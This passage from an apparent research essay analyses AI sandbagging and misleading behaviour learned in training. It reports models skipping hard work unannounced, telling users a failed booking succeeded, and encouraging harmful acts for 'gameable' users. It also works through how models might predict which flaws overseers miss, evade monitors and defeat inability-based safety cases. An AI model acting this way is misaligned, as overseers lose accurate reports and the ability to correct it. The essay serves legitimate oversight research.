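The model now makes about 65% fewer flaws, but more than 95% of the remaining flaws are the kind graders usually miss. Graders now catch about 10% of its flaws on average, down from 29%. An overseer who saw only the final model might think it was choosing flaws that graders would miss, when training had only removed the kind they usually catch.

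Training could also actively reward habits that escape notice. Greenblatt's tentative guess is that models got higher scores when they skipped parts that might fail visibly and didn't mention it. Suppose a model would get a tricky part right with probability $s$, and a failed attempt is always visible. If it skips the part, the grader notices with probability $p$. An attempt that works and an omission that nobody notices both earn full marks, and anything else earns nothing. Skipping then scores better on average if

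$$1-p>s, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p<1-s$$

A model that would succeed 60% of the time scores higher by skipping work if graders notice fewer than 40% of omissions. If it would succeed 95% of the time, skipping scores higher only if they notice fewer than 5%. Training would therefore encourage omissions on work that is both hard to do and hard to check, which is where Greenblatt saw them. The model doesn't need estimates of $p$ or $s$, because training reinforces whatever behavior scored well.

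The remaining explanation is that the model predicts what its present checker will notice and puts in less effort where it is unlikely to be caught. If so, its work should change when the checker changes. The admissions fit this explanation less well if the model is trying to hide something, because a direct question is also a check. But a model might be willing to leave something out and still be unwilling to lie about it. Greenblatt thought the early stopping looked like a learned behaviour in which the model expects, "at some level", to get away with it, so habit and prediction may not be entirely separate explanations.

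All four explanations could be true at once, and difficulty and poor training signals almost certainly account for part of the effect. Of the four, only prediction requires the model to represent anything about the person checking.

### Habits from training on human approval

Two experiments from 2024 show that training on people's judgements can produce work that those people find harder to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on a score that imitates human ratings.)

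For the questions, the team tried two such scores. One imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments for this task, and the other imitated the preferences of users on a public website that compares chatbots. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to build a similar score, so the team watched how people check programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available for its problem.

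The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge work from before and after training, without saying which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer, and students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The table compares how often they rejected wrong work from before and after training, using only cases the model got wrong both times.

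| Task and score used in training | Wrong work rejected before | Wrong work rejected after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific score | 59.0% | 34.9% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general score | 53.3% | 29.8% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | +14.3 points |

The models' work was hardly more correct after training, but people approved of it more. On the questions, people ended up worse than a coin toss at rejecting wrong answers. Students spent slightly longer on the programs from after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

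When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect scores caused the problem. Training on those scores also made the programs harder for people to read, so it did more than remove visible errors.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict people's tests. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, none of which the team had used in training. The habit therefore carried over to new checkers, but that doesn't require predicting their tests, because a program that handles two simple cases will often handle others. The score used in training also correlated with individual students' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The model could learn what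 worked on a typical student without representing any particular student.

### Habits that depend on the person

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can also teach a model to treat some people differently from others. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

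In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had worked. Greenblatt saw something similar two years later, with far more capable models. A script for setting up new computers returned an error, but the model told him the job was done. When he asked later, the model acknowledged that the script had failed.

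In another setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them, and the others preferred appropriate advice. Short background descriptions hinted at which kind of user the chatbot was talking to. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and still gave the others appropriate advice.

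The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. Encouraging everybody pays only if

$$0.02\,g>0.98\,l$$

so $g$ would have to be more than 49 times $l$. If the chatbot can tell the users apart, encouraging only the gameable ones pays for any positive $g$. Training therefore favours the selective habit whenever the conversation contains a usable clue.

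When 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxic language, so those tests didn't reveal its bad behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the behaviour often became less common, but in the booking task it became subtler.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid annotators who rate its work, so it can only learn tricks that succeed on average. Annotators who chat with the model are an exception, because the conversation reveals something about them. Research tasks could be another exception. If some training tasks come with automatic tests and others mention a quick read by a colleague, a model could learn to work differently on each kind without predicting what the colleague would notice.

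Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it cut a corner out of habit or because it predicted that overseers couldn't check the work. One commenter on Greenblatt's post had trained models on a word game in which neighbouring words must form a common phrase. The models learned to score better by insisting that their phrases were common when they weren't, and they usually didn't mention this in their reasoning. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, when the chatbot gave harmful advice, it almost always justified the advice in its private reasoning as good for the user. A model could describe its reasons sincerely and still be wrong about why it cut a corner.

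### Changing only the checker

A controlled experiment could separate prediction from the other explanations. Evaluators would give a model the same research task many times and change only what it is told about the checker. They would tell it in half the runs that a colleague will spend ten minutes reading the paper, and in the other half that a colleague will spend two days with the paper, code and logs. They would ask for complete, careful work in every run. They would then measure the true quality of every output themselves, whatever the model had been told.

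| Explanation | Effect of describing a stronger checker |
|---|---|
| Difficulty | None, because the task is equally hard |
| Poor training signals | None, because past training set the level of ability |
| Habit that works on the average checker | None |
| Habit that depends on clues about the checker | Different work, but only for clues like those in training |
| Prediction | Better work on the parts that the stronger checker can see and the weaker one can't |

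An overall improvement would not be enough to show prediction. The promise of a two-day review also suggests that the task matters, and a model might respond by trying harder at everything. Evaluators can allow for this by comparing flaws in the code, which only the second colleague sees, with flaws in the paper, which both see. Let $f$ be the share of runs with a serious flaw:

$$\Delta=\left(f^{\text{code}}_{\text{weak}}-f^{\text{code}}_{\text{strong}}\right)-\left(f^{\text{paper}}_{\text{weak}}-f^{\text{paper}}_{\text{strong}}\right)$$

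If code flaws fall from 30% to 20% with the stronger checker and paper flaws fall from 25% to 24%, then $\Delta$ is 9 percentage points, which suggests that the model put its extra effort where somebody new would be looking. If paper flaws also fall by 10 points, $\Delta$ is zero and general effort explains the result. (Even the ten-minute reader might catch some paper flaws and miss others, so the evaluators should choose ones that both readers would be about equally likely to notice.)

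Evaluators need checkers unlike any in training to tell whether a model is predicting what a checker will notice or following a habit triggered by clues. They could describe a statistician who can't read code, or an engineer who never looks at the statistics. A model that predicts what each one will notice should give the engineer weaker statistical analysis and the statistician weaker code. A model with a simple rule, such as working harder whenever the instructions mention an expert, would treat them alike.

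The experiment needs about 290 runs with each checker to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in code flaws from 30% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level. Estimating $\Delta$ takes roughly twice as many runs, because the paper flaws add their own random variation. If a model underperformed so rarely that code flaws only fell from 2% to 1%, detecting that fall alone would take about 2,300 runs with each checker.

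People couldn't thoroughly audit that many projects, so the tasks should have an automatic check, such as a dataset that exercises the rarely used branches of the code. This check must be hidden from the model, because otherwise the model would have the same strong checker to satisfy in every run. An unusually detailed description of the reviewer might also reveal that the run is a test, so the description should look like an ordinary remark in a work request.

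Some existing observations cover parts of this design. Williams and colleagues found that their trained chatbot replied differently to users who differed only in their described character. This shows sensitivity to the person giving the rating, but their training had produced that sensitivity, and the conversations were not about research. The UK AI Security Institute's finding about monitored models concerns only whether a monitor is present.

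Greenblatt noticed that models often made excuses when an AI reviewer told them something was missing, but were much more responsive when a human user even hinted at it. The models were reacting to criticism they had already received, so they didn't need to predict it. They may also have learned to give a user's words more weight than another program's.

A commenter who runs an AI security company described something closer to the experiment. Much of the company's work is making each task resemble those in training and giving the model the strong impression that people can check every aspect of its work afterwards. If that impression improves the work, the models are at least somewhat sensitive to expected checking. But the company makes both changes together, and the commenter gave no figures for either alone. Making tasks resemble those in training would also help under the poor-signals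 explanation.

Even if the results suggest that the model predicted what would be checked, its motive would remain unclear. People take more care over the parts of a report that they expect somebody to read, and a model with limited time might reasonably do the same. The evaluators should therefore record whether the model discloses what it left out. If it writes worse code for a reader who will see only the paper, disclosure lets that reader ask for more. A model that instead describes the work as complete has done what a sandbagging model would do, even if it didn't intend to.

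## How much safety can rest on a model lacking the skill?

A model's motives are hard to establish, so AI developers have often relied instead on *inability arguments*, which hold that a model could not carry out a harmful strategy even if it tried. By 2024, these were developers' main arguments that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, published that year, applied them to models that might covertly pursue goals of their own.

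*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect evidence of inability. Evaluators get direct evidence by having the model attempt the harmful task, and indirect evidence by testing a skill that the task is assumed to require. A test showing that a model can't predict what overseers will verify is therefore indirect evidence that it can't underperform unnoticed. The argument works only if underperforming unnoticed requires that skill and the test would have revealed the skill if the model had it.

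### Google DeepMind's version

In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about their model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. (A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic *situational awareness* (working out and using details of its own deployment) and *stealth* (getting around oversight) that matched the most skilled humans. The safety case therefore only had to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one of them.

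The same tests appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). One of the stealth tasks is fairly close to verifiability prediction. The model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, while a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the model has to work out what the checks will catch. However, the checker here is a program that looks for known violations, whereas verifiability prediction involves a person reading an unfamiliar analysis.

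Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. On a stealth task called Oversight Pattern, it did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models. DeepMind concluded that the model was below its threshold. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro was substantially inclined towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances, but DeepMind judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

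An inability argument matters most when a developer can't rule out that its model is inclined to misbehave. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, for example, found misbehaviour in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set up to provoke it.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, gives the two abilities a more formal role by setting a "tracked" capability level for them. A model reaches this level when, without further safeguards, DeepMind could no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. DeepMind would then assess the remaining risk periodically and add safeguards if necessary, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The older version used almost the same definition for a "critical" level, but had no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Version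 3.1 additionally requires a safety case for critical levels, but not for tracked ones.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) reported that the model was about as good at stealth as Gemini 3.1 Pro and better at situational awareness. It could tell when it was in a test environment but couldn't bypass the restrictions there, and DeepMind judged it below the tracked level. If situational awareness keeps improving, the safety argument will depend on weak stealth alone.

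In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz reports that Google's later and stronger model of that name recognised evaluations much more often. He also reports that Google couldn't rule out, in its safety summary, that Argon had reached various thresholds. Google's framework has thresholds for several kinds of risk, including weapons and cyberattacks, so this alone doesn't mean that Argon reached the stealth level.

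Barrett and colleagues reviewed the original argument and doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Two software errors did serious damage without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a coding error sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes.

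These examples weaken the argument less than they seem to. Knight lost less than $1 billion, the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and people noticed both accidents at once. The examples show that a single mistake can do enormous damage, but they don't show that a model could openly spoil research for months. Doing so for that long seems to depend much more on some ability to avoid notice.

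The reviewers' assessment of the tests is harder to dismiss. They thought the results were moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth at the level of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked it in real use, where it might have other tools and a long working history. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, and they applied the stricter standard for deployment.

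### Where METR found Anthropic's case weak

Anthropic's sabotage reports combine evidence that a model lacks certain skills with evidence about its motives and how it is monitored. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage. It was less satisfied with the claim that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic hadn't specified how complex a task had to be, and METR didn't think the claim covered simple reasoning, such as recognising a test.

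METR also found it unclear how complex an action would have to be to sabotage safety research. If a simple action is enough, a model's weakness at complex ones offers no protection. METR thought Anthropic had focused too much on how a model might spoil the execution of experiments, and too little on how it might steer a team towards less useful work. Steering would be particularly hard to check, because an overseer can't easily rerun a choice of research direction the way they can rerun an experiment.

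METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether a misaligned model would have any reason to fail tests of its general ability. Anthropic argued that it wouldn't, because people give an unreliable model less work and fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR answered that a model might fail the tests to mislead researchers about long-term trends, or to hide its abilities until a better opportunity came along.

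In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible, but it found very little convincing evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of better tooling. Five had at first said that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

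Anthropic also hadn't trained the model to bring out its ability to conceal its reasoning, so Anthropic's tests might have understated that ability. METR's preliminary results suggested that the older Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently even with its written reasoning turned off. This left METR uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment.

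"Diffuse sandbagging" on safety research is the closest to selective underperformance among the ways Anthropic thinks a model could cause harm. METR fully agreed with Anthropic's reassurance about it in 2025 but only mostly agreed in 2026, because that reassurance depended on tests the model might have recognised. METR added that it would have been less confident overall if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is much less reassuring about subtle research flaws, since people wouldn't report flaws they hadn't noticed.

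### The same argument for verifiability prediction

Let $K$ mean that a model has the skill, $F$ that it failed the test, and $H$ that it could underperform selectively without getting caught. Then

$$\Pr(H\mid F)=\Pr(H\mid K,F)\Pr(K\mid F)+\Pr(H\mid \text{not }K,F)\Pr(\text{not }K\mid F)$$

Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the model has the skill. A model without it fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 10% of the time by accident. After a failure, the chance that the model has the skill falls to

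$$\frac{0.2\times0.1}{0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.95}\approx2.6\%$$

Now suppose selective underperformance would work half the time for a model with the skill and 5% of the time for a model without it. The total risk is then about 6%, and nearly four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the model succeeds without the skill. Improving the test would do little to reduce that part.

These numbers are invented, but a model could get flawed work past overseers without the skill if they miss almost every flaw in that kind of work, or if training had left it with habits they don't notice. The argument can therefore apply only to deliberate underperformance on work that overseers check reasonably well. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that the research is good.

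Failing a test is strong evidence that a model lacks the skill only if the test is easier than the real task. A direct test of verifiability prediction would be easier in most ways, because evaluators would name the flaw, describe the reviewer and ask for a probability. A model at work would have to identify the flaw, consider who would review it and estimate the probability unprompted. But it could wait for the one kind of flaw it was confident the reviewer would miss, and it might have months of the reviewer's comments to learn from. A fair test would need to provide similar feedback and concentrate on the flaws that the model ranks as least likely to be caught.

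On such flaws, it takes fewer checks to gather evidence that a model lacks the skill than evidence that it has it. Proving that a catch rate is below 0.5% takes hundreds of checks, but to argue inability, evaluators only need to show that the rate is too high for the model's purposes. If reviewers independently check 100 of the model's safest-looking flaws and catch 5, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least about 2%, twice the 1% that a model could tolerate in the earlier example.

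Deliberate failure would weaken this evidence considerably. In the example above, if a model with the skill would deliberately fail half the time when it could have passed, the chance that a model which failed has the skill rises from 2.6% to about 13%. If it would always fail deliberately, a failure gives the evaluators no useful evidence.

DeepMind looked for sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro, using automated checks and reading transcripts by hand, and found none. But the model was often clearly aware that its environment was artificial, and in one transcript it considered "sandbagging" its secret assignment to avoid being stopped, then decided against it. Such searches can also fail. Taylor and colleagues trained some of a set of five models to underperform under certain conditions, and a team given all five couldn't reliably tell which ones they were.

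According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that models may understand their tests and monitoring better than its researchers believe. It also said that a misaligned model might underperform on a test so that it is monitored less. A model that understands its monitoring well may already have part of the skill the inability argument assumes it lacks.

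A conclusion about one model may not hold for the next. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a product more useful, so developers are building abilities that the safety argument requires models to lack. The same is true of verifiability prediction, because a research assistant that could predict what its readers tend to overlook could point it out to them.

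DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, so that one model should trigger a warning before a successor reaches a critical level. Its framework describes these thresholds only for critical levels, although DeepMind also runs early warning tests for tracked levels. Barrett and colleagues want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Developers who argue that a model can't predict what reviewers will catch could agree in advance to abandon that argument if reviewers caught fewer than, say, 5% of the flaws that a new model ranked least likely to be caught.

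### Checks chosen at random

Overseers can reduce their reliance on this argument by making part of their checking unpredictable. Suppose they wait until the work is finished, choose a share $a$ of the outputs at random, and check those thoroughly. If a thorough check catches a given flaw with probability $s$, then no forecast, however good, can bring the catch rate for that flaw below

$$a\times s$$

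With $a=5\%$ and $s=80\%$, the floor is 4%. If a model submits 50 flawed outputs and the catches are independent, the chance that overseers catch at least one is

$$1-0.96^{50}\approx87\%$$

A floor of 4% is also well above that 1% threshold. Checking one output in 80 would reach that threshold if the thorough check were equally good. If each thorough check takes two eight-hour days, checking 5% of outputs averages 48 minutes per output.

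The floor depends heavily on the flaw.

| Chance that a thorough check catches the flaw | Floor with 5% of outputs checked | At least one catch in 50 flawed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 87% |
| 40% | 2% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone with both datasets can find an overlap between training and test data, so that flaw belongs near the top of this table. A poor choice between two reasonable experiments may belong near the bottom, unless the checkers run the other experiment. When checks are random, a model therefore gains little by predicting which outputs people will read closely, but it would still gain by predicting which flaws even a close reading would miss.

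The checkers may also share a weakness that the 80% figure doesn't show. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they know how to find this kind of flaw and always catch it, and a 20% chance that they don't and never catch it. The chance that they catch at least one of 50 flawed outputs then falls from 87% to 74%. Using checkers with different backgrounds would help with this more than using more of the same kind.

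The floor holds only if nothing in an output influences whether overseers choose to check it, and if overseers have the code, data and logs from the time of the work.

Random checks work much better against many flaws than against one. If a model spoils a single crucial result, a 4% catch rate leaves a 96% chance that nobody notices. Overseers should check every crucial result and check the rest at random. Software makes wider coverage practical. METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its programming agent, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. If a monitor would recognise a bad action half the time, full coverage would raise the chance of catching it from 5% to 50%.

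### Training with weaker supervisors

Developers can also try to remove underperformance without knowing whether it is there. In a 2026 study, Ryd and colleagues tested whether this works when the supervisors are weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, a red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when instructed to, which it did in up to 90% of cases. A blue team tried to restore the model's performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems.

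The blue team had only ten verified answers and either a weak supervisor (GPT-4o-mini) or a very weak one (Llama 3.1-8B). The red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare it to resist that training.

| Blue team's method | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85% to 94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers, mathematics | 40% |
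| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83% to 99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, mathematics | None in nearly all runs |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, even with the very weak supervisor | 88% to 99% |

When the blue team used only reinforcement learning with a weak supervisor, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. When the team used only the ten verified answers for reinforcement learning, the model almost never gave a correct answer, so there was almost nothing to reward. Imitation training made the model less prone to answering wrongly, and reinforcement learning could then reward the correct answers that began to appear. Combining the two methods also worked on a model that had already learned to deceive its supervisor.

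The training worked far less well when the model could tell whether it was in training or in real use. With the very weak supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the progress from imitation, because the model learned to answer correctly in training but could still underperform afterwards. The Decoder concludes that the prompts, system settings and background information must look the same to the model in training and in real use.

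All these tasks were short and had right answers, which research often lacks. On open-ended projects, training a model to imitate a weak supervisor might still disrupt a habit of poor work, since the supervisor's answers don't all have to be good. The reinforcement learning that follows is more of a problem because it needs scores that usually favour better work. A weak grader comparing two research plans may favour the more persuasive one, as people did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Developers also wouldn't know how much performance they had recovered, because nobody knows how good the model's best plan would be.

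The red team's model underperformed whenever it received the instruction, so it never had to choose which tasks to underperform on. A model that underperformed only on hard-to-check work would already do well on anything with a right answer. Taylor and colleagues found that training on tasks where their models weren't underperforming didn't help, which suggests that developers need good examples of the hard-to-check work itself.

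Random thorough checks could supply some verified examples. Two people produce one when they spend days correcting a finished analysis, and ten were enough for most of the recovery in the experiment. The examples would also come from real work that nobody had marked for training in advance, which would make it harder for the model to behave well only in training. Nobody appears to have tested training on examples from random checks. It could teach a model to avoid the mistakes that a thorough check finds, but it would provide no examples for choices that experts still can't settle after days of checking.
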